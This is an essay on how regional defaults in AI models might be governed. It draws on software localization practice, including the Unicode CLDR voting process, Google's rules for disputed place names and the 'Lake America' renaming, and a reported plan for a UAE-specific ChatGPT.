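# Governing region-specific default behaviour in AI models: lessons from software localization

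## What a regional default is, in software and in AI models

A default is what a system does when the user has not said what they want, and a regional default differs by country, region or language community. Phones and spreadsheets have had regional defaults for decades. The same program writes dates with the month first for an American and the day first for a Briton. AI models such as ChatGPT have regional defaults too, though in many cases nobody chose them.

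Someone who has been in a job for eighteen months types "How much notice must my employer give me?" into a chatbot and adds nothing else. In Britain the legal minimum is one week, according to the government's guide *Redundancy*. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, gives the same notice periods for dismissal. In Germany the minimum is four weeks, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working life. In Austria it is six weeks, according to *Notice of termination*, a page on USP, the Austrian government's business portal. After six years in the job, the minimum would be six weeks in Britain, two months in Germany and three months in Austria.

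American employers usually don't have to give notice before dismissing someone. Most jobs in the US are "at will", which means either side can end them at any time (the federal government's *Termination guidance for employers*). The main federal wage law doesn't require notice either, according to the US Department of Labor's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. There are exceptions for union agreements, signed contracts, public employees and some states. The main federal exception requires employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*.

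So any direct answer assumes a country. A chatbot can avoid this by asking where the user works, setting out the rules of several countries, or giving only general advice, which won't help much. The language of the question is a poor clue, since the four-week rule and the six-week rule both apply in German-speaking countries, and many people work in a country whose language they would rather not use for legal questions. Models seem to rely on it anyway. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) pressed seven models for a single answer on similar topics, and found that 74.5% of the answers in English assumed the United States and 53.3% of those in Chinese assumed China.

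### Locales, languages and regions

Software makers met this problem long before chatbots existed. Their name for the work is localization: adapting a product to the language, conventions, law and expectations of a particular place. Much of the raw material comes from the Common Locale Data Repository, or CLDR, a shared database of regional conventions. The Unicode Consortium, the non-profit body behind the standard for encoding the world's scripts, maintains it. All major software systems use the data, including every mobile phone, according to the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026). (With that release the Consortium also changed what the initials stand for, to "Common Locale Data & Rules".)

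The central term is "locale". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (Unicode Technical Standard 35, 2026), the specification for CLDR, defines a locale as an identifier that refers to a set of user preferences which "tend to be shared across significant swaths of the world". A locale is therefore only a label. When a program passes the label en-GB to a service, such as the one that formats dates, the service looks up the data for that label. The data describe preferences, and a person's explicit choice to replace one of them is called an override. For example, someone whose computer follows American conventions can still choose metric units, or dates in the form 2002.03.15.

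The editors also write that a locale is just one of many sets of preferences that a website might want to remember about a user. Their other examples include time zone, meal preference, religion, party affiliation and favourite charity. CLDR holds no regional data on religion, party affiliation or favourite charity, and a website learns a visitor's religion from the visitor, not from a default for the country. The remark matters more for AI than it did for date formats because an AI model can behave as though it had such defaults. Whatever most texts in a language take for granted about God, family or government may turn up in its answers to everyone who writes in that language.

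Most locale labels combine a language with a region, so en-US and en-GB share a language but differ in region. The region can also be a group of countries, as in es-419, the label for Latin American Spanish, where 419 is a United Nations code. The Consortium's editors concede that people have "very slippery notions" of where a language code stops and a locale code starts. One reason is that very little software data depends on region alone. Currencies and measurement systems are among the few cases. Date formats depend mostly on language. English readers in any region would reject 2003年3月20日 in the middle of an English sentence, and region only determines whether to print 3/20/2003 or 20/3/2003.

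The answer to the notice question, by contrast, depends on the territory and hardly at all on the language. The label "de", for German, doesn't settle whether the answer is four weeks or six. The label es-419 doesn't identify any employment law, because no such law covers all of Latin America. Even a label that includes a country can mislead, because a locale is good evidence of how someone likes to read but much weaker evidence of where they live. An engineer in Vienna, for example, may have set their phone to en-GB because they like British spelling.

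In AI models, the closest equivalent of a locale's data is a behaviour variant, a set of model defaults for one region that departs from the general version in stated ways. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes an example, a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates Estonian curricula and teaching methods. If a model answers differently in Estonian only because its Estonian training text was different, Estonians have a regional default but not a behaviour variant, because nobody has documented how it departs from the general version.

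### Four kinds of regional default

Regional defaults vary a lot in how much they matter. One way to sort them is by the consequences of getting one wrong.

Some regional defaults are arbitrary conventions, where no choice is wrong in itself. Month-first and day-first dates both work, and they cause confusion only when a reader can't tell which one the writer used, as with 3/4/2003. Conventions also change over time. In its October 2026 release, the Unicode Consortium switched Argentina, Chile, Paraguay, Uruguay and Zambia to a preference for the 24-hour clock.

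The equivalent default in AI models is American English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, asked ten models for 50-word answers to encyclopedic questions, then classified each answer by comparing its short word sequences with those in American and British books. GPT-4o's answers were classified as American 79% of the time when the request was simply for English, and still 45% of the time when it was for British English (en-GB). For StableLM-2, a small model from a British developer, the share fell only from 74% to 70%.

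The likely source is the training data. Across 21 public datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions, American forms made up 76% of the spellings and words on which the two varieties differ. The leftover percentages are rough, since the method misjudges about 7% of news passages and a 50-word answer may contain little that differs between the varieties. The models are also at least a generation old. Still, none of them came close to the reliability of a spreadsheet set to en-GB, which puts the day first every time.

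A second kind of default fills in a missing fact, such as which currency a price is in. A program running under en-US reads "$50.00" as US dollars, while one running under en-AU reads it as Australian dollars. The Unicode Consortium advises programmers to send a currency code with every amount, because software that receives only the figure has to guess the currency from the user's territory. The notice question also has a right answer that depends on one missing fact, which the user usually knows. A wrong guess here is worse than an odd date format because it is harder to notice. A worker in Vienna who reads "four weeks" in fluent German has no particular reason to doubt it.

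Some regional defaults involve names or facts that people dispute. For example, CLDR now has a rule for brackets inside brackets so that a Portuguese menu can offer "birmanês (Mianmar [Birmânia])", meaning Burmese as used in Myanmar, with the country's older name, Burma, kept alongside. For Hong Kong, CLDR's German data include a long name that states its status as a special administrative region of China and a short name that omits it, and each software maker chooses which to use.

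In AI models, such disputes arise in whole sentences. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. The statements were paired, with one Russian and one Ukrainian framing in each pair. In one pair, the Russian statement based a claim to Crimea on historical ties, while the Ukrainian statement based it on internationally recognized borders. Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the Ukrainian side from average agreement with the Russian side, giving a score from −100 to 100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts: −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

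The Sango figure is somewhat suspect because a model that understands a language poorly may give hesitant ratings, which pull the score towards zero whatever the politics. That explanation is less plausible for Russian, which is among the best-represented languages online. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split over Taiwan, with 15 of 17 models taking inconsistent stances on the island's sovereignty when questioned in Chinese and in English. The test also marks each model out of ten, which required deciding on correct answers to a question on which Beijing and Taipei disagree.

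The last kind concerns social or moral norms, which shape what a system will discuss and in what spirit. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* notes that Facebook, Google and Apple have long removed content to operate in certain countries, and reports on plans for a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI would keep offering the global version there, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and would tell users when a restriction applied. The country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, so in Semafor's example, a user who asks about gay rights gets a message that the request breaks local law.

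According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, OpenAI would go further with the specialized version, retraining an existing model to speak the local dialect and follow Emirati law and social values. The article adds that one person involved told Semafor the chatbot should "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". That aim seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published rule that localization must not change the substance or balance of the facts.

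### Why agreement gets harder

Few people mind if the default clock format isn't the one they prefer. An Argentine who prefers "3 pm" can change one setting without affecting anyone else. A missing fact is a little harder to handle because each extra question takes the user's time, but the question has an answer, and the dispute is only over how to find it.

Personal settings don't resolve disputes over contested names. A Ukrainian who sees Crimea inside Ukraine on their own screen may still object to a Russian user seeing it inside Russia, because the complaint is about what other people learn. Defaults about norms are also difficult because people within a region often disagree. A default that suits most Emiratis, or the Emirati government, also applies to a gay teenager in Dubai and to foreign workers who had no say in it. The kinds of default also overlap. A question about gay rights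 is partly about what the law is, which has a factual answer, and partly about what the law ought to be.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose letting AI models vary in language, conventions, the context they assume when the user gives none, and a wide range of value judgements, so long as every version stays above a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. This rule easily settles cases like clocks and notice periods. Crimea is harder, because facts can settle who controls the peninsula and which borders the United Nations recognizes, but not whether historical ties count for anything. The floor's requirements can also conflict. If a law orders a model to omit something, Kazeev and Phan would have it comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the gap. If a law orders it to assert something false, they see no way to satisfy both accuracy and the law,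 so the developer must obey or leave the market. They also address an objection that a government whose laws conflict with the floor would probably raise, that the floor is itself the product of a particular culture.

### Five candidates for the decision

Who should set a default may well depend on the kind of default. A survey of Chileans can show how they write the time, but it can't establish how much notice a Chilean employer legally owes. Even so, there are five competing general answers to who should set defaults.

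A default can follow common usage, meaning whatever people in a place already do, with speakers of each language proposing and reviewing the data, as they do through the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR Survey Tool*. Governments could instead set defaults through their laws and their official lists of names and borders. A developer could keep one global standard with limited local variation, as OpenAI does in letting localization change a reply's language and tone but not its facts. Individual users could choose their own defaults by changing a setting or telling the chatbot which country they work in. Or the affected public could decide together. OpenAI has moved toward this in pilot studies where about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules, although the company kept the final say.

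## The case for common local usage: how CLDR decides

If a user hasn't said what they want, the safest guess is that they want what most people around them want. People who live there and speak the language are best placed to know what that is. CLDR is based on these ideas. According to the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR Process*, contributors should be speakers who live in the country or region, and they should supply the most commonly used form of each item.

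The simplest argument for common local usage is that people recognize it. Someone scrolling through a list of countries is looking for "Switzerland", so the Unicode Consortium's *References* tells contributors to use that name instead of the official "Swiss Confederation".

Usage can also be checked. People who disagree about the best way to write a date can still agree on how local newspapers write it, and contributors can cite dictionaries and newspaper style guides to settle the point. Sourceware's *en_CA* quotes a dispute about Linux date formats in which a developer wrote that "Locales are about what people are using" and dismissed what users ought to expect as irrelevant.

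Asking residents also guards against the drift into American English that Nayeem and Rafiei found in AI models. A reviewer in Leeds, for example, would notice the American spelling "color". Training text records usage too, but the countries that publish the most dominate it.

Finally, this approach requires very little authority. The Unicode Consortium only has to find out how Chileans write the time, so it doesn't need the standing to tell them how to write it. If a Chilean dislikes the result, their disagreement is with common usage in Chile rather than with the Consortium.

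### From proposal to release

CLDR has two releases in a normal year, and one of them is open to changes in every language. The work happens in the Survey Tool, a website where each row is one item, such as the abbreviation for September. The row shows the English text, the value now winning in the vetter's language, and any rivals. (A vetter is a person who proposes and votes on CLDR data for a language or region.)

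Each cycle begins with a shakedown, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Survey Tool phases*. Invited users look for faults in the tool, though the data they enter already counts. During the next phase, general submission, vetters fill in missing values, propose replacements and vote. For the October 2026 release, the Unicode Consortium (2026) scheduled submission to end on 10 June and the following phase, vetting, to end on 29 June. Smaller languages had a longer window, which opened in December 2025, because the volunteer groups working on them can't always keep to a company's timetable.

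During vetting, nobody can add a new value unless the winning one has triggered an error or a warning. Vetters can still change their votes, and they spend the time on disagreements. The tool gives each vetter a list of "Disputed" items, where two or more values have votes, and a list of "Losing" items, where the vetter voted for a value that isn't winning. For both, the Unicode Consortium's *Survey Tool* advises vetters to switch their vote to the winning value if it is acceptable, and otherwise to argue their case in the forum.

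The forum has one section per language. A vetter who wants a change votes for the alternative and then posts a request with reasons and links. When another vetter votes for the requested value, the software automatically posts their agreement. The Unicode Consortium's *Survey Tool Guide* asks vetters to post whenever they propose changing an approved value and to argue from evidence.

This is a sensible way to reach agreement, but it makes the final count harder to interpret. If three vetters prefer one spelling but switch because they find the other acceptable, the record shows near-unanimous support for a spelling that several vetters don't use.

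Resolution follows vetting. Vetters can still answer questions in the forum, but only the Technical Committee, the body of member representatives that runs CLDR, can change the data. The committee removes values with errors and deals with collisions, where two different items have the same text and a user couldn't tell them apart in a menu.

The committee then publishes test versions of the data, which software makers try in their own products. The alpha of the latest release came out on 4 September, about a month later than planned, and the beta was due on 23 September. By this stage the committee fixes only serious faults. The final version followed on 22 October.

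### How the votes add up

When CLDR's designers tuned the voting, they wanted to avoid Wikipedia-style feuds, which they called "wiki-battles" in an early design note, the Unicode Consortium's *Voting*. They asked how to keep out bogus data while still allowing needed changes. They also wanted to spare people the frustration of requesting a fix that fails because nobody else looks at it. These aims conflict, because making fixes easier also makes vandalism easier.

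CLDR weights votes according to who casts them. A guest has 1 vote. A vetter for an ordinary organization, such as a university, has 4. A vetter for an organization that participates fully in the Technical Committee has 6, which the Unicode Consortium justifies by those vetters' expertise and their coordination on CLDR. A committee member can cast 50 votes, but only to make a correction that the committee has approved. Otherwise, the member has the same number of votes as a vetter for their organization.

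Each organization counts once per item, at the strength of its strongest vote. If ten vetters from the same university each cast 4 votes for the same value, that value gets 4 votes, not 40. A company therefore can't win by hiring more linguists. If colleagues at the same level disagree, the latest vote wins in a committee organization, and the value with the most supporters wins in any other.

The totals decide which value leads, and they also give it one of four draft statuses:

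| Status | What the leading value needs |
|---|---|
| Approved | More votes than the runner-up, and at least 8 in an established locale or 4 in any other |
| Contributed | More votes than the runner-up, and either at least 4 votes where the previous value ranked below "contributed", or at least 2 votes from two or more organizations |
| Provisional | At least 2 votes, and no fewer than the runner-up |
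| Unconfirmed | Anything less |

Established locales are those on a list the Consortium keeps. A few items must meet an even stricter requirement. An item's status matters because most software makers ignore data marked provisional or unconfirmed.

Suppose vetters for an established locale disagree about an abbreviation. One committee organization votes for X, giving it 6 votes. Another committee organization and a university vote for Y, giving it 6 + 4 = 10. Y is ahead and has more than 8 votes, so CLDR approves it and includes it in the release, even if X was approved before.

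Y would have failed under the rules from around version 1.7. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode CLDR Technical Committee Process* then required an approved value to have 8 votes and twice as many as the runner-up, so Y would have needed 12 votes against X's 6. Under the earlier 2006 rules in the Unicode Consortium's *CLDR Technical Committee*, if vetters disagreed on an item, it went to the committee or was left unsettled. CLDR has thus moved from something close to consensus towards a simple majority of weighted votes.

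Suppose the locale already has an approved value, Z, and nobody votes for it this year. One committee organization votes for X. X gets 6 votes with no opposition, fewer than the 8 it needs to be approved. It isn't "contributed" either, because Z already had a higher status than that and only one organization supports X. X is therefore provisional. A value can't replace one with a better status, so the locale keeps Z.

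That is less perverse than it looks, because even a small change can break software. Version 38 changed the British abbreviation for September from "Sep" to "Sept". Rothenberg (2021), in *CLDR v38 and en_GB date issues*, warned that this would break programs that use the data to read dates. OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, received a report that Java could no longer read "2015 Sep 30" under British settings. Programmers aren't supposed to rely on the exact text of localized dates, but many do. Becroft (2023), in *Abbreviated months are incorrect for en-AU*, objected to the same change for Australia and couldn't find the discussion that had led to it.

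The protection also covers organizations that don't vote because they agree with the winning value. The Survey Tool Guide describes a case with three such organizations. If the value was never approved, a fourth organization can later replace it with a worse one.

The drawback is that mistakes last. In an established locale, a vetter who finds a wrong value usually has to persuade a second organization to support a correction. Changing a value is harder than the vote count suggests, because under the Unicode Consortium's *data stability*, vetters should leave an acceptable value alone even when it isn't the best one. A new form has to be "much better and in customary use". CLDR's data will therefore tend to lag behind usage, by design. This seems like a good trade for month names, but it would be a worse one for an AI model's account of an employment law that changed last spring.

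### How well the votes track usage

None of this measures usage directly. A vote is the judgment of someone who ought to know local usage. *Allow specific locales to stay open longer in submission*, a proposal on the Unicode Consortium's issue tracker, notes that even some languages managed by the committee have only one contributing organization, so there is no one to dispute its votes. Outside the established locales, that organization's vote is enough to approve a value.

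CLDR aims to follow a country's national standard as closely as possible where that standard is "widely accepted in practice", so somebody still has to judge whether people follow it. Where people ignore the standard, or where several practices compete, CLDR can hold more than one variant. German, for example, has one sorting order for dictionaries and another for phone books.

Common usage for dates is hard to judge in Canada. According to Pitt (2015), the national standard puts the year first, as in 2015-08-14. Linux then put the day first, and *locales*, Pitt's proposal, sought to bring it into line with the standard. CLDR put the year first until version 42, which switched Canadian English to the American order, with the month first.

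The switch in version 42 drew complaints. In *Intl.DateTimeFormat with en-CA locale gives unexpected values since FF 109 beta*, a web developer, bart, reported that Firefox had started printing "1/14/70". One reply defended the new format as improved data, and another said that Canadians don't write dates that way. In *toLocaleString("en-CA") is now incorrect because of Unicode CLDR issue 16399*, Carroll cited the national standard. Chrome's developers patched their own copy of the data, and version 43 of CLDR restored part of the old format.

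The correction came from users and browser makers, after the change had passed through the whole cycle. This is partly a point in CLDR's favour, because so many people see its data that a bad default attracts complaints within weeks, and these complaints had an effect. But the month-first order may not have been wrong. A commenter on Sourceware wrote that the Linux setting most often used in Canada is the American one. Canadians may have no common usage for CLDR to find, however many of them it asks.

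Clocks in Latin America are another awkward case. According to OpenJDK, version 44 moved Mexico and other Latin American countries from the 24-hour clock to the 12-hour clock. Five releases later, CLDR switched Argentina and three of its neighbours to the 24-hour clock. Habits in four countries are unlikely to have changed that fast, so one of the two decisions was probably a mistake. Vetters didn't vote on the later one, because the Survey Tool doesn't cover this kind of data. People change it by filing tickets instead.

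Even with perfect information, someone has to decide what to count. Most speakers of Punjabi live in Pakistan, but most written Punjabi uses Gurmukhi, the script of Indian Punjab. The Unicode Consortium made Gurmukhi the language's primary script for that reason, according to its *CLDR 48 Release Note* (2025). Counting speakers would have favoured the script used in Pakistan, but counting written text is reasonable for software, which mostly handles text.

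### Companies, volunteers and the committee

The most common complaint about CLDR is that companies have too much say. Both Technical Committee officers work at Google. Two committee organizations that agree have 12 votes together, while two universities have 8, or 9 if every unaffiliated speaker of the language sides with them.

It is 9 because each organization counts only once. People who sign up on their own join an "Unaffiliated" organization with guest status. They choose a value by majority, and that value gets 1 vote no matter how many of them there are.

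The volunteers' single vote can't carry a value over the threshold of 8 in an established locale. Every organization that votes through a regular vetter adds 4 or 6, so the organizations' totals are always even, and one more vote raises a total below 8 to at most 7. The single vote can't overturn a lead either, because a lead between two even totals is at least 2. It can break an exact tie, and it can provide the second organization behind a "contributed" value if the Unaffiliated group counts as an organization for that purpose.

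Kulik (2023), in *Vetting process question*, described telling people to use software in Silesian, a language of southern Poland, only for them to see "M06" instead of the name of a month. Kulik had read that a value needed four votes, so he recruited four guests. They all voted, but the data stayed unconfirmed. In a parallel thread, *Need help to understand the vetting process* (Kulik, 2023), Steven Loomis, who was leading a new committee on the problem, explained that adding more voters doesn't help.

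Registering as an organization was the way round this, but at the time the eligible bodies were mainly government agencies, major academic institutions, recognized language authorities, large technology companies and Unicode members. Kulik called these criteria "extremely unfriendly to languages that are unrecognised because of political reasons". That criticism seems fair, because a state that doesn't recognize a language is unlikely to set up an agency for it, so the speakers who most needed a way to bypass their government didn't have one. Loomis agreed that there was a problem and told Kulik that Silesian could progress without an organization if at least one person voted for the right value on each of about 62 basic items.

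The Consortium has since changed the rules. The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR DDL Subcommittee* dates the first regular meetings on "digitally disadvantaged languages" to June 2023. NGOs and tribal governments can now apply to become organizations, according to its *cldr organization*, and their vetters get 4 votes. In a language that isn't an established locale, 4 votes are enough to approve a value, so one local association can approve its own language's data. The Adyghe Language and Literature Association did this kind of work for Adyghe and Kabardian, two languages of the Caucasus. In October 2026, both reached the basic level of coverage, which lets people select the language on a phone.

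Individuals can still submit and approve data, but it can't reach even the basic level unless an organization supports it, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Opening CLDR Survey Tool early for DDL locales* (2025). Languages also need contributors just to keep their current level, because the higher levels require more items with each release. Faroese, Sardinian and Venetian dropped a level in the October 2026 release. The main data file for that release also left out 94 locales that hadn't reached the basic level.

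So the complaint about companies is weakest for small languages, where there is often no company to outvote. It has more force in large languages, where a community group needs allies to change anything. Even there, the weighting can be defended. If votes from people who sign up individually counted fully, a campaign could quickly recruit a few hundred people and change whatever names it wanted. Companies also pay for much of the work, and an organization's vetters must be native speakers or work with them, so company votes still draw on native knowledge of the language.

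A company's linguist might vote as a speaker of the language or as an employee. The difference hardly matters for the Spanish abbreviation of September, because the company might prefer the value its products already use but gains nothing from choosing a wrong one. AI developers would have more at stake if they voted on, for example, how their models describe a government that is also a customer. Giving them 6 votes to a university's 4 would then be much harder to defend.

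The committee has more power than any company. One 50-vote correction outweighs the 48 combined votes of eight committee organizations. The committee can also act without votes, because the Unicode Consortium lets it override the process "for any specific values" and sets no conditions on when. Some items are under change protection, and for these vetters can only ask the committee for a new value. The Survey Tool Guide tells vetters to justify the request in terms that people who don't speak the language can follow.

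This power is hard to reconcile with the idea that local speakers know best, since the final decision may belong to people who can't read the word in question. But somebody has to fix errors after voting closes, and a purely mechanical system would have no remedy if a group captured a small language's vote. Committee members also take complaints from the public tracker to the vetters' forum and ask the speakers there what to do, but nothing in the voting rules requires the committee to follow their answer.

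### When usage is the problem

An accurate report of common usage can still be unfair to people who do something else. In 2025 the Consortium changed the default language for Belarus to Russian, "reflecting modern usage". Software will now default to Russian if its only information is that the user is in Belarus. This may well be accurate, since Russian dominates daily life in the cities. But Belarusian is also an official language, and its speakers have watched it decline for generations. If phones and websites start in Russian, people have one more reason to use it, and the next count of usage will include the effect of that default.

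Supporters of the usage view can reply that a default doesn't forbid anything. Anyone in Belarus can still pick Belarusian, and CLDR can give separate data to a group whose practice differs. It recently split Kurmanji Kurdish from one locale into five, covering two scripts and four countries, and it plans to treat Montenegrin as a separate locale instead of a form of Serbian. This is a good answer for a minority with its own language or script.

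Following common local usage works less well for people who share a language and a country with the majority but disagree with it. CLDR has no locale for Spaniards who dislike the usual name for a neighbouring territory, though it does have separate rules for the most sensitive country names. Its older guidance might have served such people better. The 2006 rules and those from around version 1.7 called for the "most widely acceptable" data, while the current rules call for the "most commonly used". If 60% of people use a name that the other 40% find insulting, and everyone can tolerate a second name that few people use, the current wording favours the first name, while the old wording favours the second.

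How much a majority-based default matters depends on how it affects people in the minority. Those who prefer a different clock format can change it in a few seconds in a settings menu. If an AI model took its default view of divorce or religion from majority practice, a user in the minority might not know there was a setting to change, and would get the majority's opinion presented as neutral. When most people in a country hold a view, that is a good reason to tell users it is widely held, but a poor reason to assume that a particular user shares it.

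## The case for official sources and governments

Governments publish their laws and keep official lists of place names. Anyone can look up what the Canadian government calls the lake beside Toronto, even though Canadians may have no common way of writing the date. A company that follows these sources doesn't need a panel of native speakers or a system for weighing votes.

Relying on official sources is the right method for defaults that depend on the law, such as notice periods. The law also binds the company, which has to obey a country's courts or stop doing business there.

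One reason to defer to governments even where no law applies is that people can find out who made the decision. Becroft couldn't find the discussion that changed Australia's "Sep" to "Sept", whereas a US executive order has a number, appears in the Federal Register and cites the authority behind it, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. Governments are also accountable, at least in form. American voters can replace a president and courts can overrule one, but nobody outside Google can vote on its maps. The accountability argument is much weaker in the United Arab Emirates, whose people can't vote out their rulers.

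Deference also spares a company from judging disputes in which it has no standing. An American mapmaker has no particular right to tell Iranians and Saudis what to call the water between them. If it shows users in each country the name its government uses, it can at least claim to have stayed out of the argument.

### Google's rules of 2008 and 2009

Google now follows governments on the names of seas and lakes, but it started closer to the usage view. In April 2008 Andrew McLaughlin, its director of global public policy, explained that Google Earth labelled bodies of water with their "primary, common, local" names, in definitions since reposted by interfluidity. A primary name was the one in dominant use, as opposed to a nickname. A common name was one in widespread daily use, so Google would not immediately recognise "any arbitrary governmental re-naming". If a ruler renamed the Pacific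 after her mother, Google would wait until people commonly used the new name. A local name was one used by the countries that border the water, because international law gives them a special stake in it.

Google Earth showed one name when the bordering countries agreed on it. When they disagreed, the English version showed both names, each placed nearer the country that used it. The version in any other language showed only the name preferred in that language, so Japanese readers saw "Sea of Japan" and Korean readers saw "East Sea".

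McLaughlin's post never mentioned the Persian Gulf, but Ogle Earth's *Links* (2008) interpreted it as an implicit defence of Google Earth's having begun to label the gulf "Arabian Gulf" as well. A petition against the second label had grown from under 13,000 signatures in late February to 94,188 in April.

The National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an advocacy group that had already written to Google's chief executive, still objected. Its *What Do Google and Saddam Have in Common?* (2008) argued that a usage rule invites political renaming. Saddam Hussein promoted "Arabian Gulf" to rally support for his war on Iran, and Google's rule would have rewarded him for it. NIAC preferred to rely on established authorities, citing the United Nations and the US Board on Geographic Names, which both used "Persian Gulf". A reader commenting under Google's post asked what share of local people had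 to use a name before it counted, and whether the rule would accept a name that a tyrant had imposed on pain of death. Both questions were fair, and neither can be answered from the definitions.

In December 2009, Google (2009) set out a broader "hierarchy of values" for disputed places. The company's mission came first, which it took to mean showing the "ground truth" as neutrally as possible and giving users enough information to judge for themselves. That could mean drawing both the Syrian and the Israeli lines in the Golan Heights, or printing "Londonderry / Derry". Authoritative references such as treaties and the United Nations came second, with a preference for whichever was most universally recognized in each case. Local expectations came third, meaning the names familiar to users of each of Google's 32 national map sites. A group of engineers, mapping specialists, policy analysts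 and geopolitical researchers worked through each hard case.

Local law limits everything on that list, though it isn't on the list itself. Google promised to include all points of view only "to the extent allowed by local law", and acknowledged that some countries may forbid a map from showing that a dispute exists. So in 2009 a government's opinion was one reference among several, unless the government had legislated, in which case the law took precedence. Google also asked what to do when an authoritative reference doesn't match the truth on the ground, and left the question open.

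### The Gulf of America and Lake America

The question became pressing in January 2025, when President Trump ordered the federal government to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". Hardly anyone had used the new name before then. According to Michigan Public (2025), few Americans had wanted the change. The comedian Stephen Colbert had joked about it in 2010, and a Democratic lawmaker had proposed it in 2012, in a bill the lawmaker called satirical.

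The order gave the Interior Department 30 days to update the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS), the federal register of place names. According to BillTrack50's summary, it also called for a review, and possible replacement, of the members of the Board on Geographic Names. Google said it would follow the register, citing a "longstanding practice" of applying changes in official government sources, according to DW's *Gulf of America* (2025). It made the change in February, according to FOX 9's *Lake Ontario or Lake America?* Americans saw "Gulf of America", Mexicans saw "Gulf of Mexico" and everyone else saw both.

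On 27 August 2026, during a trade war with Canada, Trump also renamed Lake Ontario "Lake America". The White House's *Honoring the American History of the Great Lakes* justified the name by calling the United States the greatest protector of the Great Lakes. The Department of the Interior's *Lake America* (2026) told the naming board to "immediately rename" the lake and update the register. Two days later, Google's *How GNIS' Lake Ontario/Lake America name change in the U.S. will appear* (2026) said that Americans would see "Lake America", Canadians would still see "Lake Ontario", and people elsewhere would see both.

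No law required Google to make this change. The order binds only the federal government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google Maps adopts 'Lake America' after Trump executive order*. Other mapmakers made different choices. Rand McNally (2026) also follows the naming board, but prints the old name in parentheses where there is room. MapQuest refused to change the name, and its app rose to fourth among free downloads in the US App Store and first in Canada, according to TechRepublic's *Google Maps Renames Lake Ontario 'Lake America' After Trump Order*.

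Apple held out for a few days, then switched its American users to the new name. The Associated Press' *Apple changes Lake Ontario name to 'Lake America' for US users* (2026) notes that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told Fox that Trump had contacted the company "directly". Apple didn't comment, so it's impossible to tell whether it was deferring to the register, deferring to the president or following Google's example.

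The new name, "Lake America", also appeared in maps on Canadian websites, including those of Elections Canada and the power company Hydro One, according to Global News' *Why some Canadian website maps show 'Lake America' instead of Lake Ontario*. Crellin (2026), in *Google Maps changes Lake Ontario to 'Lake America' in US*, reported it on the site of Ontario's public liquor retailer too. A Google spokesperson said in Axios' *Google Maps switches to "Lake America"* (2026) that developers who embed a Google map can choose a region for it, and that "Lake Ontario" appears if they choose Canada. If they chose no region, the map showed the American name. Presumably these developers hadn't chosen one, because until that weekend the setting had made no difference to the lake's name.

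### Whether Google changed its rule

Google described the Lake America update as an application of its "long-standing policy" for waters whose names vary between countries. This is mostly true of who sees which name. Google Earth was already showing Japanese and Korean readers different names in 2008, though it chose them by language rather than location. Before anyone had put "Gulf of America" on a map, Google was showing "Persian Gulf" to users in Iran and "Arabian Gulf" to users in nearby Arab countries, as DW reported.

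In 2008, Google required a government's new name to come into common use before it could appear on the map at all. Google adopted "Lake America" two days after the order, when almost nobody called the lake that. Even in the order, the lake was "currently known as Lake Ontario". By the 2008 standard, the name should not have appeared on any version of the map, including the American one. The case closely matches McLaughlin's example of the ruler and her mother.

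Google has a partial defence. The 2008 rule was for Google Earth, and Google Maps may have copied national registers for years before anyone noticed. The United States also borders the lake, so its name counts as local. But the 2009 hierarchy doesn't support the decision, since it favoured the most universally recognized reference and was meant to make every point of view easy to find. An American who opens the map now sees one name, with no sign that the country on the opposite shore uses another.

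So the rule about audiences is old, while the rule about evidence has changed from use to registration. It is unclear when that happened.

An older page from the USGS, which provides staff for the naming board, describes "formal recognition of present-day local usage" as one of the board's primary principles since 1890. As long as the board worked that way, following the register meant following usage that specialists had checked. A presidential order breaks that connection, and Trump's weren't the first of this kind. *Lake Ontario Gets a New Name*, from Wisconsin Geospatial News, points out that the Obama administration had renamed Mount McKinley as Denali before Trump changed it back, though Denali was at least the name many Alaskans already used.

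Even when Google follows official sources, it also has to decide which governments to believe on which subjects. Russia has claimed four more Ukrainian regions as its own since 2022. In January 2025, a user in Russia told DW that Google Maps still showed all four as part of Ukraine. This seems like the right decision, and borders may well deserve different rules from lake names.

### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

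A mapmaker can look up a lake in a government register, but no government keeps a comparable register of correct answers about its history, its rulers or its treatment of minorities. An AI company that wants to defer to a government on those subjects has to get its instructions another way. It might negotiate them privately, and the planned ChatGPT for the UAE seems to be an example.

When Semafor broke the story in February 2026, OpenAI officials described the specialized version as a tool for the UAE's government, and the details weren't final. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the tool would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, given the company's own limits on localization.

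OpenAI could add such a line during the same further training that teaches its existing model the local dialect, without building a new model.

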